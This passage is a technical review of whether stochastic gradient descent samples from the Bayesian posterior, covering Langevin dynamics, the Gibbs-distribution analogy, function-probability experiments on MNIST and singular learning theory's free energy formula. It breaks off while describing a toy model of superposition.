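# Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior? The evidence from statistical physics

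## Background: training, Bayesian inference and the language of equilibrium

Engineers train nearly all neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants, which adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors. Bayesian inference is a far older theory of learning from data, in which every hypothesis starts with a probability that rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis accounts for the observations. The two can be compared because SGD involves chance. Someone who trains the same network a thousand times on the same data gets a thousand different sets of weights, which follow some distribution. Some researchers think this distribution is, exactly or roughly, the one that Bayesian inference prescribes, while others think the resemblance is superficial. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, call the relationship a long-standing open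 question in the theory of deep learning.

Much of the argument uses the language of statistical physics, which studies large systems under constant random disturbance. Its terms carry over to neural network training almost unchanged, which makes it easy to borrow results along with assumptions that may not hold for neural networks.

### Training by SGD

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. The letter θ stands for all the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be billions. Training requires N examples, each an input with its correct output, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the network does on a single example. The training loss is the average over examples:

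L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

It helps to picture L as the height of a landscape over the space of weights. Gradient descent computes the slope ∇L and takes a step downhill. With many examples the exact slope is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of S examples:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L_batch(θ(old))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The estimate is right on average, but each batch's estimate differs from the true slope by a random amount, called the gradient noise. The covariance of this noise (a table of how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together) is C(θ)/S, where C(θ) measures how much the slope varies between individual examples, so larger batches give less noise.

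For small learning rates one can replace the discrete steps by a continuous motion. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/S) C(θ)^½ dW

where dW is pure random jitter of equal strength in every direction. One SGD step covers η units of this time and adds a variance of η²C/S, which is why the learning rate and the batch size enter the noise only through their ratio η/S. The factor C(θ) reshapes the jitter, so that it can be strong in one direction and weak in another, and different at different places in the landscape.

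With a constant learning rate, the weights never quite come to rest. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes how SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. This bouncing suggests a comparison with a probability distribution. Under the traditional schedule, where the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the bouncing dies out.

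### The posterior as a Gibbs distribution

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(θ), which states how probable each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the outputs in the data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(θ|D) = p(θ) p(D|θ) / p(D)

The denominator p(D), the evidence, is a single number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

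Now let the loss on an example be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The likelihood is then exp(−N L(θ)), and the connection with physics takes one line:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) exp(−N L(θ)) = exp(−E(θ)), with E(θ) = N L(θ) − log p(θ)

A physical system with energy E, in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, has the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E/T). If E is the negative log of the likelihood times the prior, the posterior is a Gibbs distribution at T = 1. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that with a Gaussian prior, −log p(θ) becomes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Engineers already add this penalty, called weight decay, to the loss, so E is close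 to what they minimise in practice.

Because of the factor N, even a small difference in average loss can make a large difference in posterior probability. If two settings of the weights have equal prior probabilities and their average losses differ by only 0.001, then with 60,000 examples the one with the lower loss is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as probable under the posterior.

A tempered posterior softens or sharpens this preference by multiplying the data term by a constant β, the inverse temperature, which is the same as raising the likelihood to the power β. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) explains that as β goes from zero to one, the distribution changes smoothly from the prior to the posterior. Two papers may give different temperatures for the same training run simply because they define temperature differently. Some authors divide the whole energy by T, including the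 prior term, which for a Gaussian prior tempers the likelihood and also changes the width of the prior. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) instead treats the number of examples N as the inverse temperature and the average loss as the energy.

The rest of the dictionary follows from that line. The table combines entries from LaMont and Wiggins with entries from Zdeborová and Krzakala's *Statistical physics of inference* (2015).

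| Bayesian inference | Statistical mechanics |
|---|---|
| Weights | State of the system |
| Minus log-likelihood | Energy |
| Prior | Density of states (how many states there are of each kind), or an extra term in the energy |
| Training data | Quenched disorder: random features of a material that stay fixed while the rest moves |
| Evidence | Partition function Z, the sum that normalises the Gibbs distribution |
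| Minus log-evidence | Free energy |
| Posterior | Gibbs distribution at T = 1 |
| Single most probable setting of the weights | Ground state, the state of lowest energy |

Everything in the table is an identity between formulas. These identities hold for any model with a prior and a likelihood, whether or not anyone trains it, and by themselves they imply nothing about where SGD ends up.

### A ball in two wells

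What physics adds is an account of how a moving system comes to have a Gibbs distribution in the first place. Imagine a ball in a landscape with two wells and a ridge between them. The ball rolls downhill, and random kicks of equal average strength in every direction keep disturbing it. This is Langevin dynamics:

dθ = −∇E(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

This equation has the same downhill pull as the one for SGD and differs only in its noise, which has the same strength everywhere and in all directions.

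To see why the Gibbs distribution results, follow the probability density p of the ball's position. Two currents carry it. The slope pushes probability downhill, at a rate p∇E, and the kicks spread it from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate T∇p. The net current is

J = −p∇E − T∇p

If p ∝ exp(−E/T), its slope is ∇p = −p∇E/T, so the second term becomes +p∇E and cancels the first at every point. There is then no net flow, so the density doesn't change. Any other starting density approaches this one over time, as long as the landscape keeps the ball from escaping to infinity.

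Suppose the left well is narrow and deep, while the right well is ten times as wide but one unit of energy shallower. At T = 1 the right well holds about 10 × e⁻¹ ≈ 3.7 times the probability of the left, so the ball spends roughly 79% of its time there. At T = 0.2 the ratio drops to 10 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.07, and the right well's share falls to about 6%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes depth matter more relative to width. A network has a width in each of its many directions, and these factors multiply, so broad regions can hold a very large share of the probability. Smith and Le show that a posterior sample lands in a given well with a probability equal to that well's share of the total evidence.

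Langevin dynamics also satisfies detailed balance, which means that in equilibrium every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Suppose two passes cross the ridge, one in the north and one in the south. Under detailed balance, the ball crosses each pass equally often in both directions. With a different kind of noise, it might go over mostly by the northern pass and return mostly by the southern one. The share of time in each well could then stay constant while probability kept circulating. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state, and for such a state the cancellation above no longer guarantees the Gibbs form. Whether SGD settles into one depends on its noise.

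A process is ergodic if, given enough time, it visits every region in proportion to its long-run probability. An infinitely high ridge would destroy ergodicity, since a ball released on the left would never reach the right well. A finite ridge preserves it in principle, but the equilibration time (the wait until the starting point no longer matters) can be impractically long. Under Langevin dynamics, the time to cross a ridge of height ΔE grows like exp(ΔE/T). This factor is about 22,000 for a ridge ten times the temperature and 10¹³ for one thirty times the temperature. The ball explores its own well quickly, so for a long time it is in equilibrium within that well but far from equilibrium across the two.

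Statisticians have the same problem when they deliberately sample posteriors. Zdeborová and Krzakala note that Monte Carlo methods, which sample by making many small random moves, eventually give exact answers if they satisfy ergodicity and a balance condition, but that this can take time exponential in the size of the system. For neural networks, *From Global to Local* (2025) therefore proposes judging sampling algorithms by how well they capture the posterior around one solution.

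*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that where the ball ends up also depends on whether one removes the noise before or after waiting. If one turns the noise off first and then waits, as in noiseless gradient descent, the ball stays in whichever well it started in, however shallow. If one waits with some faint noise left on and only then lets the noise vanish, as in the Bayesian calculation, the ball ends in the deepest well.

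SGD can still be turned into a real sampler. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, did so by adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every update. With step size ε, the variance of the added noise is ε, while the variance from the random batches is proportional to ε². As the steps shrink, the added noise dominates the gradient noise and the updates become Langevin dynamics. The training settings then have Bayesian counterparts. For squared-error loss, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) identifies a temperature T and a weight-decay coefficient γ with an assumed noise variance of T/2 in the data and a prior variance of T/γ. The method is slow because shrinking the steps also slows exploration. In their first demonstration, Welling and Teh used a million updates to recover a posterior with two peaks over two parameters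 from 100 data points.

Ordinary SGD omits the added noise, so the claim that it still samples from the posterior implies that gradient noise and the random starting point together have the same effect.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

That claim comes in several strengths, and people on both sides slide between them.

The most ambitious claim, the *global weight claim*, is that the final weights of independent training runs follow the posterior over the whole weight space. In the two-well picture, we can test this by releasing many balls, letting each run for as long as training lasts, and counting how many end in each well. The claim is false if the fraction in each well differs from that well's posterior mass by more than chance allows. Another test, which takes less computation, is to compare two learning rates. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so if the two rates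 lead to different final distributions, at least one of those distributions is not the posterior.

The *local weight claim* is that, within the region where training ends, the weights follow a tempered posterior at some temperature that depends on the learning rate and batch size. It does not cover which region that is. Mandt and colleagues work with this version for a loss that is close to a quadratic bowl. Hennick and De Baerdemacker extend it to flatter and more irregular regions, with a correction for how easily SGD can reach each part. A distribution within the region that no single temperature fits would refute the claim, for instance one with a higher temperature along one direction than another. Circulating probability flow alone would not refute it, because the density can still have the Gibbs form, but would remove the usual reason for expecting that form.

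The *function claim* concerns input-output functions rather than weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the function's probability is the total probability of all of them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) claims that, for each function f, the posterior probability of f is close to the probability that a network trained from a random start ends up computing f. To make functions countable, the paper identifies each one with its labels on a fixed test set, typically of 100 inputs with two possible labels, which still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. A function that training finds often but that has low posterior probability, or the reverse, counts against the claim. How much it counts depends on what "close" means. A discrepancy of a factor of ten is negligible for some purposes and far too large for others, so anyone who makes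 the claim needs to specify a tolerance.

The *qualitative claim* is the weakest. It holds that training and the posterior favour the same broad kinds of solution, such as simple functions over complicated ones, though not necessarily with the same probabilities. Only a large mismatch would refute it. Training would have to reliably miss a kind of solution that holds nearly all the posterior probability, or reliably find a kind that holds almost none.

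The global weight claim is strong in any form. The local weight claim and the function claim are strong if they are meant to be exact or to hold for neural networks in general, but much more modest if they are meant as approximations for particular networks and settings.

If the global weight claim were exactly true, the other three would follow, but refuting it would not refute them. Anyone arguing that SGD "is not Bayesian" therefore has to specify which claim they dispute. Training might reach the wells in the wrong proportions and still be in equilibrium inside each one, so the local claim would hold. It might also assign the wrong probabilities to weight settings that all compute the same function. Both weight claims would then fail, but the function probabilities could still be right. The local claim does not imply the function claim either. If different wells contain different functions,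 the wrong proportions between wells give the wrong function probabilities, even when the distribution within each well is right.

### Who holds what, and why it matters

Mandt and colleagues treat SGD as a sampler, at least near a solution, as do Hennick and De Baerdemacker. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also does, calling SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler" when steps and batches are small and the gradient covariance varies slowly. Others use the posterior as an approximation. Mingard and colleagues regard it as the main influence on which function training finds, and the details of the optimiser as a correction. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) derives one set of equations for both Bayesian inference and the end state of Langevin training, but notes that the noise of ordinary SGD has more structure. A third group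 holds that training is a different process. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, find that gradient noise differs fundamentally from Langevin noise, and Huang and Deng describe training as generally out of equilibrium.

Whether SGD samples from the posterior matters in practice because it determines how hard the theory has to be. A posterior follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data, and most of what one wants to know about it comes from a single quantity, the free energy. LaMont and Wiggins consider the simplest case, a model with K parameters in which different parameter values always give different predictions. When the number of training examples N is large, the model's expected loss on a new example exceeds the lowest possible value by K/(2N). Ten parameters and a thousand examples give an excess of 0.005.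 Neural networks break the assumption, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, but the formula still holds if K is replaced by a coefficient no larger than K. Neither version of the formula includes the learning rate, the batch size or the starting point.

To describe all the paths training can take, theorists have to follow a probability density over the whole weight space from the first step, under noise that varies with the weights. Ziyin and colleagues say that solving the equation for this density is an open problem in almost all high-dimensional cases. If the posterior approximates the distribution of trained networks well enough, theorists can predict how a trained network will behave on new data without solving that equation.

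## The case that SGD samples from the posterior

Researchers give two kinds of argument that SGD samples from the posterior. Some focus on the weights and treat gradient noise as a form of thermal noise. Others ignore the weights and count how often training arrives at each function. The two arguments share few assumptions, so a reader can reject the first and still accept the second.

### Can gradient noise do the sampling?

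The argument about weights starts from Welling and Teh's 2011 sampler, in which added Gaussian noise eventually becomes much larger than the gradient noise. Their convergence argument therefore requires little of the gradient noise beyond finite variance and independently chosen batches. But it applies only once the steps are so small that gradient noise is negligible even in the direction where it is strongest, so it doesn't cover the earlier stage, when the algorithm behaves like ordinary SGD. They estimate that crossing the posterior at such a step size takes about N/S steps, or one pass through the data.

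Six years later, Mandt and colleagues studied SGD without the added noise, at a constant learning rate, once the weights are fluctuating near a minimum. They assumed that the gradient noise is Gaussian, which is plausible for an average over many examples, and that its covariance C is the same throughout the region. They also assumed that the steps are small enough for the continuous equation to hold, and that the loss, including the prior, is a quadratic bowl L = ½θᵀAθ, where the matrix A holds the curvatures, all of them positive.

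The weights then move like a ball on a spring under random kicks, and their long-run distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/S) C

The posterior in the same bowl is also a Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/N. For a network with a single weight, SGD's variance is ηC/(2SA) and the posterior's is 1/(NA). Setting η = 2S/(NC) makes them equal, so in one dimension SGD with this learning rate samples from the posterior.

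With more weights, the same learning rate applies in every direction. If the noise and the curvature have the same axes, the ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's along axis i is ηNcᵢ/(2S), where cᵢ is the noise variance along that axis. This ratio acts as a temperature for that direction. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and two directions with noise variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the best single learning rate by Mandt and colleagues' formula is 0.02. SGD's variance is then 1.9 times the posterior's in the first direction and a tenth of it in the second.

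To correct this, they replace the learning rate with a matrix proportional to C⁻¹, which shortens the steps in directions where the noise is strong. Under the four assumptions, this preconditioned SGD samples from the exact posterior. But the matrix is impractical for a large network, because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights.

The paper tested these methods on small regression problems and measured each one's KL divergence from the posterior, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. On protein data with 45,730 examples and 8 features, plain SGD at its best learning rate had a divergence of 1000.9. Using the full matrix reduced this to 1.8, compared with 4.5 for Welling and Teh's Langevin sampler. On a data set for recognising skin in images, with only 3 features, plain SGD did better than the Langevin sampler, with 0.471 against 0.905. On wine-quality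 data the theory closely predicted the spread of SGD's weights, but plain SGD was still a poor sampler, with a divergence of 18.7.

Averaging the weights can also correct the shape of SGD's distribution, and it takes less computation than using the matrix. If the data are plentiful and really do come from the model, C equals A, and SGD's weights spread equally in every direction, whatever the shape of the posterior. Mandt and colleagues show that averaging these weights over one pass through the data gives their distribution roughly the posterior's shape, provided the data set is large compared with the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest.

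These results support the local weight claim for a modified SGD in a simple bowl. The paper's aim was a sampler for statisticians that needs little compute, not a description of how engineers train networks. According to the paper, little can be said in general about the earlier phase, before SGD reaches the bowl. Even near the end of training, the assumptions are doubtful for large networks. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence that such assumptions often fail for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164.

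### Which minimum?

A theory of one bowl can't explain why training ends in that bowl and not another. Smith and Le took up this question with the Bayesian evidence. They approximated the energy around each minimum by a quadratic and obtained

−log(evidence) ≈ E(θ₀) + ½ Σ log(λᵢ/λ)

Here E(θ₀) is the energy at the minimum, λᵢ is the curvature of the energy in direction i, and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, which sets how narrow the prior is. The sum penalises minima whose weights need precise settings. Suppose two minima have the same energy, but one is twice as curved as the other in 100 directions. The evidence for the sharper minimum is lower by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. To match the broader one, its energy would have to be lower by about 35, a difference of only 0.035 in the average loss over 1,000 training examples. Still, if the two fit equally well, a posterior sampler will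 practically always land in the broader one.

Carrying this over to SGD would require the gradient noise to be Langevin noise, and Smith and Le say it is not. They relied instead on an earlier finding by Keskar and others that small batches steer networks away from sharp minima, much as Langevin noise would. Their only other assumption was that the noise is Gaussian. They had some evidence for this from plotting the gradient of a single weight in a small network at the start of training. The distribution across individual examples had two peaks, but the distribution of averages over batches of 30 had one peak and only a slight skew.

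They then trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This fits their theory, in which the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, but it would also fit any theory in which that ratio controls the long-run distribution, whether or not the distribution has the Gibbs form. These runs used no weight decay, which amounts to an infinitely wide prior, for which the formula above gives no finite answer. When Smith and Le added weight decay, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably.

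Researchers still use the claim that SGD samples weights from the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes SGD as a Gibbs sampler, citing Welling and Teh and Mandt and colleagues. Neither cited paper shows this for plain SGD in general, because Welling and Teh add noise, and Mandt and colleagues need a preconditioning matrix to match the posterior exactly.

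Hennick and De Baerdemacker ran a more direct test. They trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share that a Langevin sampler put there. The raw shares differed, with SGD favouring one cluster. After they corrected for how easily SGD moves through each region, the shares agreed almost entirely. They chose the strength of the correction by fitting their predicted distribution to the observed one, so the agreement depends on one adjustable number. The result supports the "almost Bayesian" view on a toy problem, but it also shows that uncorrected SGD was not sampling from the posterior.

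### Counting functions

The second argument does not rely on equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues tested whether training and the posterior give each function the same probability. For a function f and a training set S (S no longer denotes the batch size), they defined two quantities.

- **P_B(f|S)**, the Bayesian probability. Draw random weights from the prior, throw away every network that gets any training example wrong, and count how often the remaining networks compute f. For a function that fits the training set this equals P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the share of random networks that compute f and P(S) is the share that fit the data. For any other function it is zero.
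- **P_SGD(f|S)**, the training probability. Start from random weights, train until the end of the first epoch (a full pass through the data) at which the network classifies every training example correctly, and note which function it computes. Repeat many times and count how often f turns up.

The likelihood in the first definition is 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for all others, so this posterior differs from the cross-entropy posterior in the background section. Among functions that fit the data, relative probability depends only on the prior.

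The group estimated P_SGD directly, by training between ten thousand and a million networks for a typical experiment and discarding the runs that never reached perfect training accuracy. P_B is much harder to estimate, because a random network will essentially never classify 10,000 images correctly. They therefore used a Gaussian process. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance can be computed from the architecture. Conditioning that Gaussian on the training labels gives a posterior that is easy to sample. This works for squared-error loss, but for cross-entropy the group needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, which was less reliable.

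In the main experiment, the group trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained the network a million times with plain SGD and squared-error loss, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

Across all 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, the average posterior probability is about 10⁻³⁰, but a few tens of functions had 90% of the probability, and they were the same for SGD and the posterior. A function's probabilities under SGD and the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

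Accuracy alone doesn't fully explain the match. There are 166,751 ways to label 100 images with at most three mistakes, and being accurate wouldn't make two methods concentrate on the same few tens of them. But the match is less informative than a plot of hundreds of functions suggests. In the experiment, mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so one can predict a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. A few hard images account for most of the mistakes. To a good approximation, then, the experiment shows that SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on the same handful of difficult digits.

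The group found strong correlations in other settings, including convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a recurrent network (LSTM) on film reviews, and a small data set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. Changes to the architecture shifted both probabilities in the same direction. When they added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each patch of an image, the most accurate function they had found became more probable under both training and the posterior.

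Some of these comparisons are weaker than the main one. With cross-entropy loss, expectation propagation gave probabilities that were too low, so the group multiplied them by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the digits but 115,000 for the film reviews. The film-review plot can therefore show only that the two methods rank functions similarly, not that their probabilities agree.

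They also ran a check that avoids the Gaussian process, using a network with seven binary inputs, which is small enough to sample directly. They drew its weights at random ten billion times and kept the draws that fitted 32 training examples. The resulting probabilities were of the same order of magnitude as SGD's. With cross-entropy loss, SGD returned the most probable functions about twice as often as sampling from the posterior did.

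### Why a biased search can still look Bayesian

SGD follows the slope of the loss and stops once it fits the data, so it is not obvious why its results should match those of random sampling. Mingard and colleagues explain the match by volume. P_B(f|S) is proportional to the volume of weight space that computes f, weighted by the prior. P_SGD(f|S) measures the set of starting points from which training arrives at f. If the volumes of different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, training should reach a function with a very large volume from a very large set of starting points, even if SGD's search is strongly biased.

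Suppose function A has 10¹⁰ times the volume of function B, and that the search favours B by a factor of 10³, meaning that each unit of B's volume attracts a thousand times as many runs as a unit of A's. The odds that training returns A and not B are

10¹⁰ / 10³ = 10⁷

That is ten million to one. Someone who trained the network a thousand times would almost certainly get A every time and might conclude that the search was unbiased. But training makes B a thousand times too likely relative to A. The function claim therefore fails for B if it has to hold within a factor of ten, though these runs would almost certainly not reveal the failure because B would not appear in them.

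However, a large ratio between two functions is not enough for the argument, because the number of low-probability functions also matters. Suppose there are 10⁸ different functions like B. Together they have 1% of A's posterior probability, so a posterior sample is still A about 99% of the time. But with the same search bias, training returns some function like B ten times as often as A.

Replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones makes the posterior much less concentrated, which produces something like this second case. The table gives the overlap between samples from training and samples from the posterior in this experiment and three others, all with squared-error loss.

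| Task | Optimiser | Share of posterior samples on functions found by both | Share of training runs on functions found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| MNIST digits, 20% random labels | SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Ionosphere | Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews | Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |

With random labels, three quarters of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, and the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the posterior. On the ionosphere data, by contrast, more than half of the posterior's probability was on functions that no training run produced. The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs, so some of the missing overlap is probably due to the small sample.

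The match between SGD and the posterior fails where the volume argument predicts it should. This supports the argument, but it restricts the claim about functions to problems where a few functions dominate. The amount of data matters for the same reason. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the runs of Adagrad, a variant of SGD, found functions that also appeared in the posterior sample. Adagrad's test error was also about half the posterior's, 2.68% against 5.29%. Either the optimiser has a helpful bias of its own, or the infinitely wide Gaussian process approximates the real network's posterior poorly.

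Mingard and colleagues compare the volume argument to a finding about evolution. Evolving RNA molecules tend to reach the shapes that the most genetic sequences produce, because a search comes across those shapes first, even without reaching equilibrium. They think this is a better analogy than a ball in a heat bath, since their networks stop training as soon as they reach a perfect score.

Alexander Matthews and others proved in 2017 that, for linear regression, gradient descent from a random Gaussian start gives exact posterior samples, even without gradient noise. Suppose a model has two weights, and the data fix the first at 1 but don't constrain the second. Gradient descent moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its random starting value, which is a draw from the prior. The posterior also has the first weight at 1 and the second distributed as in the prior. Very wide networks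 with tiny learning rates behave like linear models, so a version of the proof extends to them. But this limit doesn't fully describe ordinary training. When Mingard and colleagues sampled from it on the digits task, the samples missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

### Batch size and optimiser

Mingard and colleagues also varied the batch size and the optimiser, neither of which appears in the posterior, and found clear differences on the digits task.

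With the optimiser Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, the error instead fell from 1.88% at a batch size of 32 to 1.22% at 128. The choice of optimiser mattered about as much. At a batch size of 128 with cross-entropy loss, the error was 2.63% for Adagrad and 1.02% for RMSprop, another variant of SGD. Training with Adam for 64 more epochs after fitting the data lowered the error to about 1.7% and brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior's.

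The paper calls these second-order effects. They are small on a scale that runs from 1 down to 10⁻³⁰, and they don't undermine the explanation of why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all. But a factor of 2.5 in the error rate is what matters to an engineer choosing an optimiser, and the posterior doesn't account for it.

The small test set makes these comparisons coarse. Two networks that agree on all 100 test images count as the same function, even if they disagree on thousands of other images. Doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of training runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion.

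### Follow-ups since 2025

More recent work has narrowed the function claim. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the term "strong (Bayesian) volume hypothesis" for the idea that the probability of ending at a given setting of the weights depends only on its prior and its loss. The paper does not accept this as literally true, because equilibration takes too long and because SGD's distribution differs from the Bayesian one at small scales, even in a simple toy model. It defends a looser version, in which the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimiser only has to pick among low-loss weights "in a reasonably fair way".

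*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the 2021 study's first author, reports a result that supports the volume argument. On tasks with binary inputs, the variance of the initial weights controls how strongly the prior favours simple functions. Raising the variance far enough weakens this bias, and the networks then generalise poorly, including those trained with standard optimisers, as the argument predicts. The thesis also finds that prior probabilities follow Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The most probable function is then 10¹⁰ times as probable as the ten-billionth, so ratios like the one in the example above are not unusual.

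But the thesis revises the answer to the original question, in a section headed "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network". It concludes that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down as networks begin to learn features. In the infinitely wide network behind the Gaussian process, the hidden layers keep their initial random features, and training only changes how the last layer combines them. Training a real network also changes the features. In a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, Mingard found that the last layer needed a width of at least 1,000 to fit the training data perfectly when the random features were frozen, but only 20 when all the layers could learn.

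This makes the Gaussian process a less reliable estimate of the posterior for narrower networks, which weakens the evidence for the function claim in those networks. The claim could still hold, because a finite-width network has its own posterior, in which the features can also adapt to the data. *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, from the same group, uses such a posterior but matches it to Langevin training, not ordinary SGD.

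## The view that the posterior is a useful approximation

Many researchers who use the posterior to study neural networks don't believe that SGD samples from it. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, would work out the Bayesian case first and then ask how far SGD departs from it, because theorems are available for the Bayesian case, while nobody has proved comparable ones about the paths that SGD can take.

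In *basics of bayesian learning*, Vaintrob makes a similar division using terms from physics. Bayesian learning corresponds to thermostatics, the study of systems in equilibrium, and SGD to thermodynamics, which here means the study of how systems change. Vaintrob says that the two agree in certain limits but not in realistic networks, and considers the equilibrium calculation a valuable first step that is sometimes a good approximation. Vaintrob also points out that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general. If SGD sampled exactly from every network's posterior in a reasonable time, it would be doing something that no known fast algorithm can do for every model.

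### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The most developed theory of this kind is Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. In a classical model, where different parameter values always give different predictions, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior shrinks to a Gaussian around the minimum. In a neural network, different parameter values can give the same predictions. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Minima where this happens are degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat, or flatter than a quadratic bowl, in at least one direction.

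The learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate a minimum is. It is unrelated to the weight-decay coefficient, which Smith and Le also write as λ. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a lower λ means more volume at low loss. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1. The two volumes shrink like ε^½ and ε^¼, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

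Murfet says in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, that if the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, however many weights the model has. For example, a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of eight squares has two free directions and λ = 4.

This volume determines how much posterior probability a region holds. Let n be the number of training examples and L the lowest average loss in the region. The likelihood exp(−n × loss) suppresses any weights whose loss is above L by much more than 1/n. The weights that survive fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total posterior weight is roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is Watanabe's free energy formula:

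F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

The region with the lowest F contains most of the posterior probability. λ is d/2 for a classical model with d parameters and smaller for degenerate models. In the classical case, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. λ also controls how well Bayesian predictions generalise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives their expected excess loss on new data as λ/n, which for a classical model is the K/(2N) from the background section.

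### Two regions in competition

Suppose a network has two regions of good weights. Region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Region B fits the data better, with a loss of 0.09, but has λ = 50.

| Training examples n | F for region A | F for region B | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | A |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | B |

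The loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only like log n, so the region that fits better eventually becomes more probable. The switch is abrupt enough that a thousand examples before or after it, one region is thousands of times as probable as the other.

The exact location of the switch is less certain because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior and the shape of each region. If that constant were 100 higher for region B, the switch would move from about 48,600 examples to about 59,500. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that terms of every order can compete in this way.

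SGD doesn't change at 48,600 examples, because each update uses the average loss over a batch and doesn't depend on n. If a ridge separates A from B, a training run already in A stays there until noise carries it over, and the free energy formula doesn't include the ridge's height. If there is a downhill path from A to B instead, a run with little noise will follow it even with 10,000 examples, when nearly all of the posterior is in A. So either the run or the posterior can move from A to B without the other.

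Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observed the first of these in a small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5.

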